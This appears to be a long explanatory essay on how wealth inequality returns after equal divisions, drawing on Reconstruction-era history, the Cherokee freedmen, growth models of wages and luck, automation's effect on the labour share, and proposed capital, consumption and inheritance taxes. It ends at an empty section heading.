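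The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the sons' figures are estimates based on occupation and place of residence. Two farmers in the same county count as equally rich even if one owns ten times as much land, which could hide a remaining gap. But the same method detects the fathers' losses in 1870, so it can detect a large gap.

Inherited business skill doesn't seem to explain the recovery. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories and presumably had as much commercial ability. They also recovered in counties that grew little cotton, where knowing how to run a plantation was less useful. Ager and colleagues think connections are a better explanation. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less, and a historian of North Carolina found that over 60% of textile mill owners came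 from prominent planter or farming families. The evidence on marriage is indirect, because the economists inferred wives' family backgrounds from the wives' first names, ages and birthplaces.

Political power helped the whole landowning class. Most planters kept their land, and Southern states passed vagrancy laws and laws against luring workers away, which made it harder for freed people to leave for better pay. This helps explain why rich white landowners stayed far ahead of the people who had been enslaved, but it can't easily explain why slaveholders caught up with other rich white landowners, who benefited from the same laws.

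"Recovered" also means only that the sons caught up with other white Southerners. The whole region had fallen behind the North. Southern fathers had lost wealth relative to equally rich Northerners, and about a quarter of that loss remained among their sons in 1900.

### How inequality came back

In Russia, China and the American South, inequality returned for different reasons, and advice could have addressed only some of them.

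| Cause | Where it mattered | What a financial adviser could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Bad information | Russians who gave vouchers away or never used them | Explained what a voucher was and how to use it |
| Fraud | Russian funds whose directors disappeared | Checked licences and spread the money |
| Forced sales | Russians who needed cash at once | Found a better price or a loan |
| Networks | Relatives in China, marriage and business ties in the South | Very little |
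| Skills and values passed on in families | China, probably less so in the South | Supplied skill in investing, but no other kind |
| Political power | Closed share sales and loans for shares in Russia, labour laws in the South | Almost nothing |

The causes of inequality that an adviser could address all come from the voucher programmes, and they took effect quickly. Russians kept or lost their claims in less than two years, whereas networks and family skills took one or two generations to restore an elite's position. An adviser could therefore prevent much of the early loss, but people's grandchildren could still end up unequal.

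### Free land in the Cherokee Nation

Freed people in most of the South received no land. In Georgia tax returns, black people's property was worth 1/36 as much as white people's in 1880 and 1/16 as much in 1910, although black incomes were about a third of white incomes by 1900.

The Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, had also allowed slavery and sided with the Confederacy. After the war, the United States forced it to grant full citizenship to the people its citizens had enslaved. Any citizen could claim unused public land by fencing and using it. Miller (2010), in *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, compared the Cherokee freedmen with freed people in the former Confederate states.

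| Male household heads who owned a farm, 1880 | Black | Non-black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation | 67.8% | 70.4% | 2.6 points |
| The South | 12.3% | 52.1% | 39.8 points |

Black farmers in the Cherokee Nation owned 24.7 acres on average, about two-thirds as much as other farmers there. Black farmers in the South owned 9.4 acres, 17% as much as white farmers. The difference lasted for at least another twenty years. In 1900, 90% of black adults in Cherokee farming households lived in homes their household owned, compared with 28% in the South.

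The land is a convincing explanation because the two places were otherwise alike in important ways. Enslaved people had owned almost nothing in either, and before the war both had about $120 worth of livestock per person. Land seems to have narrowed the gap despite discrimination against freed people. The Cherokee had not wanted to give them citizenship, and in 1885 a Senate committee heard complaints of violence, unfair trials, poor schools and denial of the vote.

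Congress also offered free public land in five states through the Southern Homestead Act of 1866, but only about 4,000 black people had applied by late 1869, and many of their farms failed. Applicants had to go in person to a distant office, maps were old or missing, white neighbours were hostile, and settlers generally had to find their own seed, tools and food until the first harvest. An adviser could have helped with the forms and the maps. In the Cherokee Nation, federal officials helped freed people get seed and tools, and stopped others from driving them off their claims.

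Two other rules probably helped the equality last. People could keep claiming unused land, so someone who came of age in 1885 could own a farm without inheriting one. Only Cherokee citizens could hold land, so outside speculators could not buy it from families who needed cash. In Russia, speculators bought vouchers from families in that position.

Owning land also seems to have helped the next generation. The Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres And (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality*, a summary of Miller's later published research, reports that in 1900, black children in the Cherokee Nation were more likely to attend school and be literate than those in the South. The Georgia lottery had no such effect, perhaps because most winners already had some property, while the Cherokee freedmen started with almost none.

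Miller's figures compare groups, however, and wealth could still be very unequal within each one. The cattleman Zack Foreman, who was born into slavery, became rich enough to have his own railway line. *American Indians and Land Monopolies* (Harmon, 2003) recounts Senator Henry Dawes's complaint that a few "enterprising business men" in the Cherokee and four neighbouring nations had taken most of the common land. Dawes was arguing for breaking up that land, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But free access to land guaranteed people only a minimum, and ambitious ranchers were free to fence far more.

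Dawes's remedy was to divide the land equally among the members of each nation, once and for all. In 1898 Congress passed the Curtis Act, which set out to abolish the Cherokee government, give each citizen an allotment of land and open the remaining land to settlers. Freed people's families would keep a share of the land, but their children would lose the right to claim more.

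## Wages as an equalising force, and automation

A freed man in the Cherokee Nation who reached adulthood with nothing could fence a piece of unused land. Someone in the same position today can usually earn a wage and save part of it. Saving from wages narrows relative gaps in wealth, because saving $5,000 in a year adds 50% to the wealth of a person with $10,000 but only 0.5% to that of a person with $1 million. In the thought experiment, luck, spending habits and illness would keep widening the gaps, so the resulting inequality would depend partly on how much saving from wages offset them.

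### How wages close a gap

The economist Joseph Stiglitz described this pull towards equality in a 1969 growth model. In the basic version, people start with unequal wealth but earn the same wage, save the same fraction of their income and receive the same return. Their wealth converges over time.

Suppose the average person owns $200,000 and has an income of $50,000 a year, $30,000 from wages and $20,000 from capital. Capital returns 10% a year, before subtracting the 6% that wears out. Everyone saves 24% of their income, which averages $12,000. This just replaces the worn-out capital, so average wealth stays the same. The table follows one person who starts above the average and one who starts below it.

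| | Richer person | Poorer person |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start of the year | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Wage | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Income from capital | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving (24% of income) | $14,400 | $9,600 |
| Capital that wears out | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Change in wealth | −$3,600 | +$3,600 |

The richer person saves one and a half times as much as the poorer one but has three times as much capital to replace. In one year the $200,000 gap between them shrinks by $7,200, or 3.6%.

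The general rule takes only a few steps. Let x be a person's wealth divided by average wealth. Let a be the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages, and let n be the rate at which capital wears out or growth dilutes it. (Growth dilutes capital because a larger economy needs more of it.) In a steady state, total saving just makes up for these losses, so average saving is n times average wealth. A fraction a of this saving comes from wages and is the same for everyone. The rest comes from returns and is proportional to each person's wealth. Each year, therefore,

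change in x = a × n + (1 − a) × n × x − n × x = a × n × (1 − x)

The equalising rate, λ, equals a × n. It is the fraction of the gap between a person's wealth and the average that closes each year. Redistribution has the same form in Boghosian and colleagues' yard-sale model, so wages affect wealth as if the state took a fraction λ of everyone's wealth each year and shared it out equally.

If n is 6%, a labour share of 60% gives a λ of 3.6% and halves a gap in about 19 years. A labour share of 10% gives a λ of 0.6% and halves the gap in about 115 years. If the labour share is zero, the gap lasts for ever. Someone who lost everything would take just as long to get back to half the average wealth, and would never recover if the labour share were zero.

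Wealth converges less completely if wages differ. Each person's wealth then moves toward a level proportional to their wage, so a surgeon who earns $300,000 would end up 7.5 times as rich as a cleaner who earns $40,000, even if both saved the same fraction of their income.

Differences in saving also leave a lasting wealth gap, but usually a limited one. At the wage and return in the example, wealth levels off at $300,000 for someone who saves 30% of their income and at about $129,000 for someone who saves 18%. Only a person who saves more than 60% would keep getting richer without limit. If automation cut the labour share to 10% and total income stayed the same, the return before wear would rise to 22.5%, and anyone who saved more than about 27% would get richer without limit. With no wages at all, saving anything above the average 24% would be enough.

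Wages can also fail to equalise wealth if richer people save a larger fraction of their income, as Americans with high lifetime earnings do. *Pareto Superiority of Unegalitarian Equilibria in Stiglitz' Model of Wealth Distribution* (Bourguignon, 1981) showed that a stable division into two classes can then exist alongside the equal outcome. A society that started equal could stay equal, but if a large disturbance brought it close to the two-class outcome, wages would not return it to equality.

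### Wages against luck

Stiglitz's basic model has no luck in it. In 2000 the physicists Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combined a pull towards the average with random returns. People in their model spend a fraction of their wealth on what others produce, and everyone receives about the same income from these sales, so the sales have the same effect as equal wages. Wealth eventually settles into a stable distribution, and its top has

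Pareto exponent = 1 + 2λ/σ²

where σ is individual risk. (Bouchaud and Mézard use σ² for half the variance, so their version has no 2.) The lower the exponent, the more the richest hold.

The equation treats saving as automatic. Bisin says on the Stone Center's podcast that he and his colleagues rebuilt this kind of model with people who choose how much to save and how to invest, and found that the conclusions "didn't change that much".

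*Wealth rheology* (Burda, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the Gini coefficient of the same distribution. The table shows the results of both formulas, with n again at 6%.

| Labour share | λ | Years to halve a gap | Exponent and Gini if σ is 20% | Exponent and Gini if σ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6% | 19 | 2.8 and 0.39 | 29.8 and 0.10 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 39 | 1.9 and 0.52 | 15.4 and 0.15 |
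| 10% | 0.6% | 115 | 1.3 and 0.73 | 5.8 and 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | Never | No stable distribution; Gini approaches 1 | No stable distribution; Gini approaches 1 |

Better advice can offset the effect of automation on inequality. At 20% individual risk, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 10% raises the eventual Gini coefficient from 0.39 to 0.73, close to the current American figure. But if advisers also persuaded people to diversify until their individual risk was 5%, the Gini coefficient would be 0.25, lower than before automation. Because the formula squares risk, cutting risk to a quarter makes up for a sixteenfold fall in λ, so the labour share could drop from 60% to below 4% before inequality exceeded its original level.

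If λ is zero, reducing individual risk cannot stop the wealth distribution from widening unless it removes that risk completely. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021) explains that without reallocation of wealth, the distribution widens indefinitely.

Wealth would also take a long time to reach the figures in the table. Burda and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who started with equal wealth. With the exponent set at 2, the Gini coefficient rose from 0 to 0.5 at a speed proportional to σ². Cutting risk (σ) to a quarter would make the rise take sixteen times as long, provided λ fell enough to keep the exponent at 2. Bouchaud and Mézard calculate that with a λ of 1% and a risk of about 14% a year, rich and poor people change places over roughly a century.

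They also found that the pull is weaker if people trade with only a few others. In simulations where each person had four trading partners on average, a few people began to hold a fixed share of all wealth once 2λ/σ² fell to about 0.3, however large the population was. An economy with a labour share of 10% and individual risk of 20% has this value. If everyone trades with everyone, the exponent stays above 1 and this condensation doesn't happen.

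The pull towards equality has probably been much weaker than 3.6% a year. With individual risk of 20%, the exponent of about 1.5 that Stachurski and Toda report for wealth implies a λ of only 1%. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, estimated the rate directly by fitting a similar model to American wealth inequality from 1917 to 2012. The rate was positive until the 1980s and has been negative since, which means that gaps have widened faster than they would through luck alone. Their estimate combines wages with other influences such as taxes, inheritance and the higher returns of the rich, so wages may still have been narrowing the gaps, but by less than other forces widened them. They also conclude that even the positive rates were too low for the distribution of wealth to stabilise in any practical length of time. The table is therefore a better guide to whether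 advice and automation raise or lower inequality than to the level of inequality in any particular year.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel argue that automation would completely end the equalising effect of wages. Capital has so far needed workers, so as rich people accumulated it, its return fell and wages rose. In their view, this has corrected inequality that came purely from accumulating capital.

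How far this correction goes depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20% more equipment per worker. As capital accumulates, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. Capital's share then falls to 25% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to about 49% at an elasticity of 2.

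There is strong evidence that the elasticity was below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result to be very robust for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input. Finally, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas better technology should have made it accelerate if machines could already have replaced workers easily.

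Piketty believes the elasticity was already above 1. As evidence, he cites mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce and its share of income dipped. If the elasticity had been below 1, the scarcity would have raised that share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses once economists exclude housing and account properly for wear and changes in the price of capital goods.

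They nevertheless think Piketty will be right about the future. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, adding capital no longer makes workers scarce. Labour's share of income then approaches zero, and so does λ.

After an equal division, though, full automation would at first make incomes more equal. Trammell and Patel calculate that if every American's wealth were in the same index fund, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, because income would come to match the distribution of wealth. By the same reasoning, the coefficient would fall towards zero if everyone owned the same amount. Surgeons would no longer earn more than cleaners, because neither would have a job. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) similarly attributes the rise in inequality that follows a fall in labour's share of income to the very uneven ownership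 of capital, which an equal division would remove.

In an automated economy, nothing would close the wealth gaps that opened after an equal start. Young people now build up wealth by saving from their wages. Trammell and Patel point out that under automation, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its capital could essentially never recover, and neither could someone who lost their endowment to a fraudster in the first year.

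The timing of automation therefore matters. Automation soon after the division would remove differences in pay before they had made people's wealth very unequal, but if it came fifty years later, it would remove the means of closing gaps that had already opened.

### How far capital has replaced labour so far

The US labour share has fallen but is still far from zero. Popular Information reports an official figure of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a labour share of about 52.4%. In Stiglitz's model, with n at 6%, the whole fall since 2000 would increase the time needed to halve a wealth gap from about 18 years to 22.

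It isn't clear how much of this fall comes from machines replacing workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms charging prices further above their costs. The economist Alex Imas told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that the accounting has also changed in many ways, and that one study that kept it constant found no fall.

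AI probably explains little of the fall in the labour share before 2026. Haver Analytics, whose measure leaves out some taxes, estimates that the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, and found no sign by early 2026 that investment in AI had pushed it lower. The official share has since dropped by about a point, but two quarters are too short to separate the effect of AI from ordinary fluctuations. In the same interview with Patel, Imas said that studies of American employment showed almost no effect of AI across the economy, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior software developers.

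Trammell added that no product yet has a fully automated supply chain. A factory may run almost without workers, but people helped to make its machines and extract its materials. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about 50% of the income from American computers and electronics, and this share has been very stable.

### Whether the labour share would reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a falling labour share need not reach zero. He sees two ways it could. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had a comparative advantage. Or people could keep earning something while capital grew so much faster that wages became a negligible part of income.

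The second route requires the return on capital to stay high no matter how much capital accumulates. Savers will stop adding to their capital unless it earns enough to replace what wears out, plus perhaps 3–5% a year. If shortages of land or energy eventually pushed returns below that level, accumulation would stop. Capital might then receive 60% or 70% of income, and Albrecht thinks the economy would spend a long time in this range even if capital's share was on its way to 100%. At a capital share of 70%, wages would still halve gaps in about 39 years.

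Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors need higher returns to cover the loss, which makes endless accumulation less likely. Faster obsolescence also raises n, and therefore the equalising rate. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips, which run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. If all capital lost value at 30% a year and the labour share were 10%, λ would be 3%, almost as high as in an economy with a labour share of 60% and ordinary machines. Owners of old fortunes would have to keep replacing their capital, and other people could catch up by saving from even small wages. But if the labour share were zero, faster obsolescence would make no difference.

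*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about partial automation. In its model, the owners of AI gain at first, but as long as some essential tasks need people, scarce human work limits what AI can add. Inequality then falls back towards its earlier level. It stays high only if AI can do every essential task. In that case, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, and most income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital.

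The IMF working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) estimates the effects of partial automation. It fits a model to British households and assumes that AI will take over tasks on about the same scale as earlier automation.

| Change in the Gini coefficient, in percentage points | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

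AI makes wages more equal in this model because it replaces tasks mainly in well-paid jobs. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th. But high earners also own the most capital, especially shares and other risky assets, so they gain most when returns on capital rise. If AI also makes high earners more productive, wage inequality falls by less, or possibly not at all.

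The estimates for wealth would not apply to a society that had just divided its wealth equally. If everyone held the same assets, a higher return would benefit everyone equally. More equal wages would then help keep wealth more equal, although a higher return would favour people who saved more.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives a different reason to expect a positive labour share, arguing that people will keep paying for goods and services whose value depends on a human providing them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. As machines make other things cheap, people will have more money left for these. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of past shifts in spending between agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print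 by 44%, but an AI-made print by only 21%. Imas allows that the labour share may still shrink.

In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, the equalising rate is the fraction of their wealth that people spend on what others produce. If Imas is right, the rich will keep spending enough on other people's work to maintain some pull towards equality. If they bought only what machines produced, their money would go to the machines' owners.

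In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell accepts that even a mild preference for human services could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. If machines multiply while the number of workers stays fixed, an extra machine eventually adds almost no satisfaction, so people spend nearly all their money on human services.

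But Trammell thinks this outcome is unlikely, because the money could go to other things instead. Some will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented inventions. Countries at war and firms in lawsuits will always want more resources than their opponents. Some people may never have enough of other things, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up time, and an hour spent watching a human performer can't be spent on automated entertainment, which may be far better. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6% of national output.

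In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. Knowing only horses, yogurt and yurts, this person might have expected people to get enough of all three and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, inventors created so many new things to buy that singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas had earlier given a more hopeful example from the Industrial Revolution, when the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would take over jobs and cause mass unemployment. They did take over those jobs, but people spent the savings on services, which created new jobs. Both agreed that the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of what machines can make, and nobody has good data on this.

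Even a high labour share would not equalise wealth if a few people earned most of the wages. Forethought's essay raises the possibility that the labour share stays substantial only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages become a negligible part of the economy. Since each person's wealth tends towards a level proportional to their wage, the entertainers' high pay would make wealth more unequal. Jobs such as nursing and teaching, which employ many people at similar pay, would do far more to keep wealth equal.

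In *Dos Capital*, Zvi objects that this debate assumes people will go on owning the capital. He argues that AIs that could hold property might invest better than any human and end up with nearly all of it. Jan Kulveit, whom Zvi cites, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, in which case people could remain equal to one another while owning almost nothing.

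## How much redistribution would have to continue

If wages stopped closing the gaps that open after an equal start, a tax could do so instead. In the simplest version, used in Boghosian and colleagues' yard-sale model, everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth and receives an equal share of the proceeds. Collected once a year, this tax narrows gaps as wages do, so it adds τ to the equalising rate, λ.

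### The tax needed to offset luck

With no wages, λ equals τ, and the formula for the Pareto exponent becomes 1 + 2τ/σ², where σ is individual risk. Turned round, it gives the tax that produces any chosen exponent:

τ = (exponent − 1) × σ² / 2

For an exponent of 3, the tax has to equal σ². That is 4% a year if individual risk is 20%, but 0.25% if good advice has cut the risk to 5%. The table gives the tax for other levels of inequality.

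| Long-run Gini coefficient | Pareto exponent | Yearly tax if σ is 20% | If σ is 10% | If σ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.375 | 3 | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

For comparison, Boghosian and colleagues report that most countries have wealth Gini coefficients between 0.60 and 0.80, and that most of the few remaining hunter-gatherer societies are at 0.25 or below.

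If capital earns 5%, a 4% tax on wealth takes four-fifths of that income, while a 0.25% tax takes a twentieth. If full automation raised the return to 20%, the 4% tax would take only a fifth.

The last steps towards equality take the most redistribution. Lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes almost five times the tax. In Boghosian and colleagues' yard-sale model, it takes 6.35 times as much redistribution, and lowering it further to 0.10 takes another 6.35 times as much.

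Any remaining wages reduce the tax needed. If the labour share is 10% and capital wears out or is diluted at 6% a year, wages provide a λ of 0.6%. A tax of 3.4% would then be enough for an exponent of 3 at 20% risk, and no tax would be needed at 5% risk.

A low tax can keep luck from creating large gaps, but it is very slow to close gaps that have other causes. A 0.25% tax takes about 277 years to halve a gap, compared with 17 years for a 4% tax. Someone who lost their endowment to fraud would get little help from the lower rate in their lifetime.

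### Lasting differences are harder to offset

Now suppose a small group's wealth grows g percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, because its members save more or earn higher returns. Let x be a member's wealth divided by average wealth. Each year the faster growth adds g × x, the tax removes τ × x, and the equal payment adds τ:

change in x = g × x + τ × (1 − x)

If τ is larger than g, x stops changing when it reaches

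x = τ / (τ − g)

If g is 1%, a 2% tax holds the group's members at twice the average wealth, and a 1.2% tax holds them at six times the average. If the tax is 1% or less, they pull away from the average without limit.

The size of the economy limits how far a group's wealth can rise above the average, because a group that becomes rich enough raises the average itself. Allowing for this, a very small group's share of all wealth approaches 1 − τ/g. Under a 0.5% tax, it would end up with half. Boghosian and colleagues found the same formula for the richest person's share in the yard-sale model, with the advantage of the rich in place of the group's faster growth.

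The required tax rises with the return on capital because it depends on g. If the saver reinvests everything and the spenders consume two-fifths of their returns, the saver's wealth grows 2 percentage points faster than theirs at a 5% return, and a 4% tax would hold it at twice the average. At a 20% return, the difference is 8 points, and the tax would have to be 16%.

An adviser can lower g if the group's advantage comes from better returns, but can do little if it comes from thrift. A government would still have plenty of time to notice the problem. Under a 0.5% tax, a group whose wealth grew 1 percentage point a year faster would take about 250 years to become six times as rich as the average person.

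### What these calculations leave out

The equal payments narrow gaps in wealth only if people keep them. If everyone spent the payment on top of what they would have spent anyway, a flat tax would shrink every fortune by the same proportion and leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. This is a serious problem, because the average Swedish heir had used up half of their inheritance after seven years. An adviser could help by investing the payment before the client sees it.

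The formulas also leave out how people respond to the tax. In practice, a wealth tax gives people a reason to save less, hide assets or move them abroad. This incentive would begin on the first day, when everyone's wealth is still equal and a flat tax redistributes nothing.

A progressive tax avoids some of this. If the state taxed only wealth above five times the average, at 2%, nobody would pay at first. A group whose wealth grew 1 percentage point faster than average would level off at about ten times the average, because the tax on the upper half of its wealth would then cancel the extra growth. But the tax would raise much less money for people at the bottom.

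Finally, somebody has to value private businesses every year, and their owners know more about them than the tax office does.

### The case for taxing capital, and its costs

Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a high, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think democracies would accept redistribution more readily than they do now. The state would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and people tend to regard income from inherited capital as less fair than income from a job.

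They also expect the tax to do more damage than it does today, because growth in an automated economy comes from saving, which pays for the next year's robots. If capital returns 20% a year and people save half of that return, the economy grows by 10% a year. If a tax led them to save only 40%, it would grow by 8%, and after 50 years it would be only 40% as large as it would have been without the tax.

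The other danger is capital flight. Equipment rarely moves, but investors can send new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the return is 5% and all new investment goes to the other country, after about a decade that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax. At a return of 100%, this takes a year. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

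Tax havens are easy to pressure today because their economies are small. Trammell and Patel worry that under automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They conclude that the tax would need strong international coordination, and they have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help by catching cheats and making promises more credible.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at no more than about 5%. In a fully automated economy with a 5% return, that income would equal 0.25% of all wealth each year. By the formula above, sharing it equally would produce an exponent of 3 if individual risk were 5%, but one far below 3 if it were 20%.

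### Would workers pay the tax?

Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as their labour still matters. The argument depends on how savers respond. Suppose they will hold capital only if it earns 4% after tax. If the state takes a fifth of the return, capital has to earn 5% before tax, and investors stop replacing machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

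International coordination would keep capital from moving abroad, but it would not stop people from saving less. Albrecht also sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's position. If machines can easily replace workers, capital's share of income rises, but firms also cut back more on capital when a tax makes it more expensive.

Whether workers lose overall depends on how the revenue is used. In a simple economy where capital always receives 40% of income and doesn't wear out, the tax just described would shrink the capital stock by about 31% and wages by about 14% in the long run. If the revenue were paid out equally to everyone, a worker with no capital would be about 2% worse off on the average wage and about 9% better off on half the average wage.

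So Albrecht is right that the tax can make a typical worker poorer, but it can still help the poorest workers and reduce inequality. Zvi makes the related point that Albrecht seems to be asking how well off workers are, when the question was how unequal people are. If labour's share of income ever reached zero, there would be no wages left to fall, so Albrecht's objection applies to the decades before that.

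The objection also assumes that savers insist on a fixed return. None of these writers measures how people have responded to actual wealth taxes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Taxing consumption instead

The economist Tom Holden would tax what people spend. As Zvi summarises the argument, inequality in consumption is what matters, and taking capital away reduces investment if it is the only input to production.

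A consumption tax doesn't penalise waiting to spend. If $100 earns 5% for 20 years, it grows to $265. If a fifth of all spending goes in tax, the owner can buy $80 worth of goods now or $212 worth later, so waiting multiplies what they can buy by 2.65, the same as with no tax. A 2% wealth tax would cut the return to about 3%, and the $100 would grow to about $181.

Trammell and Patel accept that in an economy where output is proportional to capital, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone creates no inefficiency. But they point out that ownership still ends up completely concentrated. People who spend very little pay very little tax, so their share of wealth keeps growing.

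The revenue may also be too small. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year, a 20% tax on that spending raises 0.6% of all wealth. Equal payments of that size, if people saved them, would add 0.6 percentage points to the equalising rate. To match a 4% wealth tax, the state would have to collect 4% of all wealth each year, which is more than people spend.

Trammell and Patel think the choice between taxing consumption and redistributing capital depends on why inequality matters. A consumption tax could equalize living standards, though they think a progressive one would slow growth about as much as a tax on capital. Only redistributing capital would also spread the power that comes with owning it. They say that if people did not care about that power, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the income.

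### What each instrument corrects

Taxes on wealth and consumption are not the only options, and the others work on narrower causes of inequality.

| Instrument | What it would correct | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax paid back equally | Gaps from luck, saving or returns, if the rate is high enough | A weaker incentive to save |
| Consumption tax paid back equally | Unequal living standards | Fortunes that nobody spends |
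| Inheritance tax with grants at birth | Unequal starts in life | Gaps that open during a lifetime |
| Minimum spending rule | Very high saving rates | Luck and unequal returns |
| Pooled funds for small savers | Higher returns for the rich | Unequal saving |
| Equal shares in a public fund that nobody can sell | Loss of the whole endowment | Private fortunes |

An inheritance tax once a generation could replace a yearly wealth tax. Over 30 years, a 4% yearly tax takes about 71% of a fortune that would otherwise have kept its value, and a 0.25% tax takes about 7%, so inheritance taxes of 71% and 7% would take about as much. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for everyone. They expect this to reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would, because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their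 own future spending.

Zvi doubts that an inheritance tax would raise much if very rich people, or AIs that own property, never die. He also thinks a tax high enough to matter would badly distort people's decisions.

A minimum spending rule directly limits how much people can save. In the earlier example with a 5% return, making the saver spend 2% of their wealth a year would stop their fortune from outgrowing everyone else's. At a 20% return, the minimum would have to be 8%. Trammell and Patel admit that some people would meet the minimum by paying for things closer to investment, such as research. Zvi objects that nobody can define spending clearly enough, and that forcing very rich owners to consume would waste enormous resources.

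Pooled funds would raise small savers' returns without taking anything from the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, and using taxes or regulation to encourage fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. If access to private companies gave rich investors an extra percentage point of return a year, containing that advantage would take a tax of more than 1%. Giving everyone the same access would make that tax unnecessary.

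### Universal basic capital and shares that nobody can sell

Trammell and Ho compare universal basic capital, which gives people assets of their own, with other schemes by who controls the capital. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only through the politicians they elect. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, also gives the government votes as a shareholder. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the votes and receive the dividends themselves, wherever the company moves.

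Imas similarly argued in the interview with Patel that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, whereas shareholders have property rights. But Imas worried about which assets to give people. Patel asked what would happen if they received shares in Anthropic and those shares became worthless while some robotics company took over.

If everyone got the same shares and kept them, picking the wrong company would leave the recipients equal to each other but poorer than private investors who owned the winner. Using a broad index fund would avoid the need to pick one company, but it would miss companies that had not yet sold shares to the public.

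Trammell replied that the state doesn't have to tax the same assets it hands out. It could raise money from a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and buy shares for everyone without seizing part of whichever company was famous at the time.

Imas added that universal basic capital would take too long to help someone who lost their job within six months. A negative income tax, which tops up the pay of anyone below a minimum, could start on the day it became law.

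If people can sell their shares, some soon will, as many Russians sold their privatization vouchers. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling. They also note that Americans can't legally borrow against future Social Security payments, and unsellable shares would need a similar rule, because a person who pledged all their dividends to a lender would in effect have sold the shares.

Equal shares that nobody can sell put a ceiling on inequality. If the public fund holds a fraction φ of all wealth and every person has an equal claim on it, then

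Gini coefficient for all wealth = (1 − φ) × Gini coefficient for private wealth

If the fund held half of all wealth and private wealth had a coefficient of 0.75, as American wealth does now, the overall coefficient would be about 0.38. Even if one person owned all the private wealth, the overall coefficient could not rise above 0.5.

The ceiling stays fixed only if the fund grows as fast as private wealth. Suppose the fund starts with half of all wealth and pays out its entire return, while private fortunes grow by 3% a year. After 30 years, the fund would hold 29% of the total, and the ceiling would have risen to 0.71. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest as much of its return as private owners do, so it would pay smaller dividends.

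A rule against selling would also prevent a family from using its largest asset to pay for an operation. But it would protect people from fraud, panic and their own impatience without the state having to supervise how they used the rest of their money. New generations could take part if each person's share lapsed at death and every newborn received one.

### Where real schemes stand in late 2026

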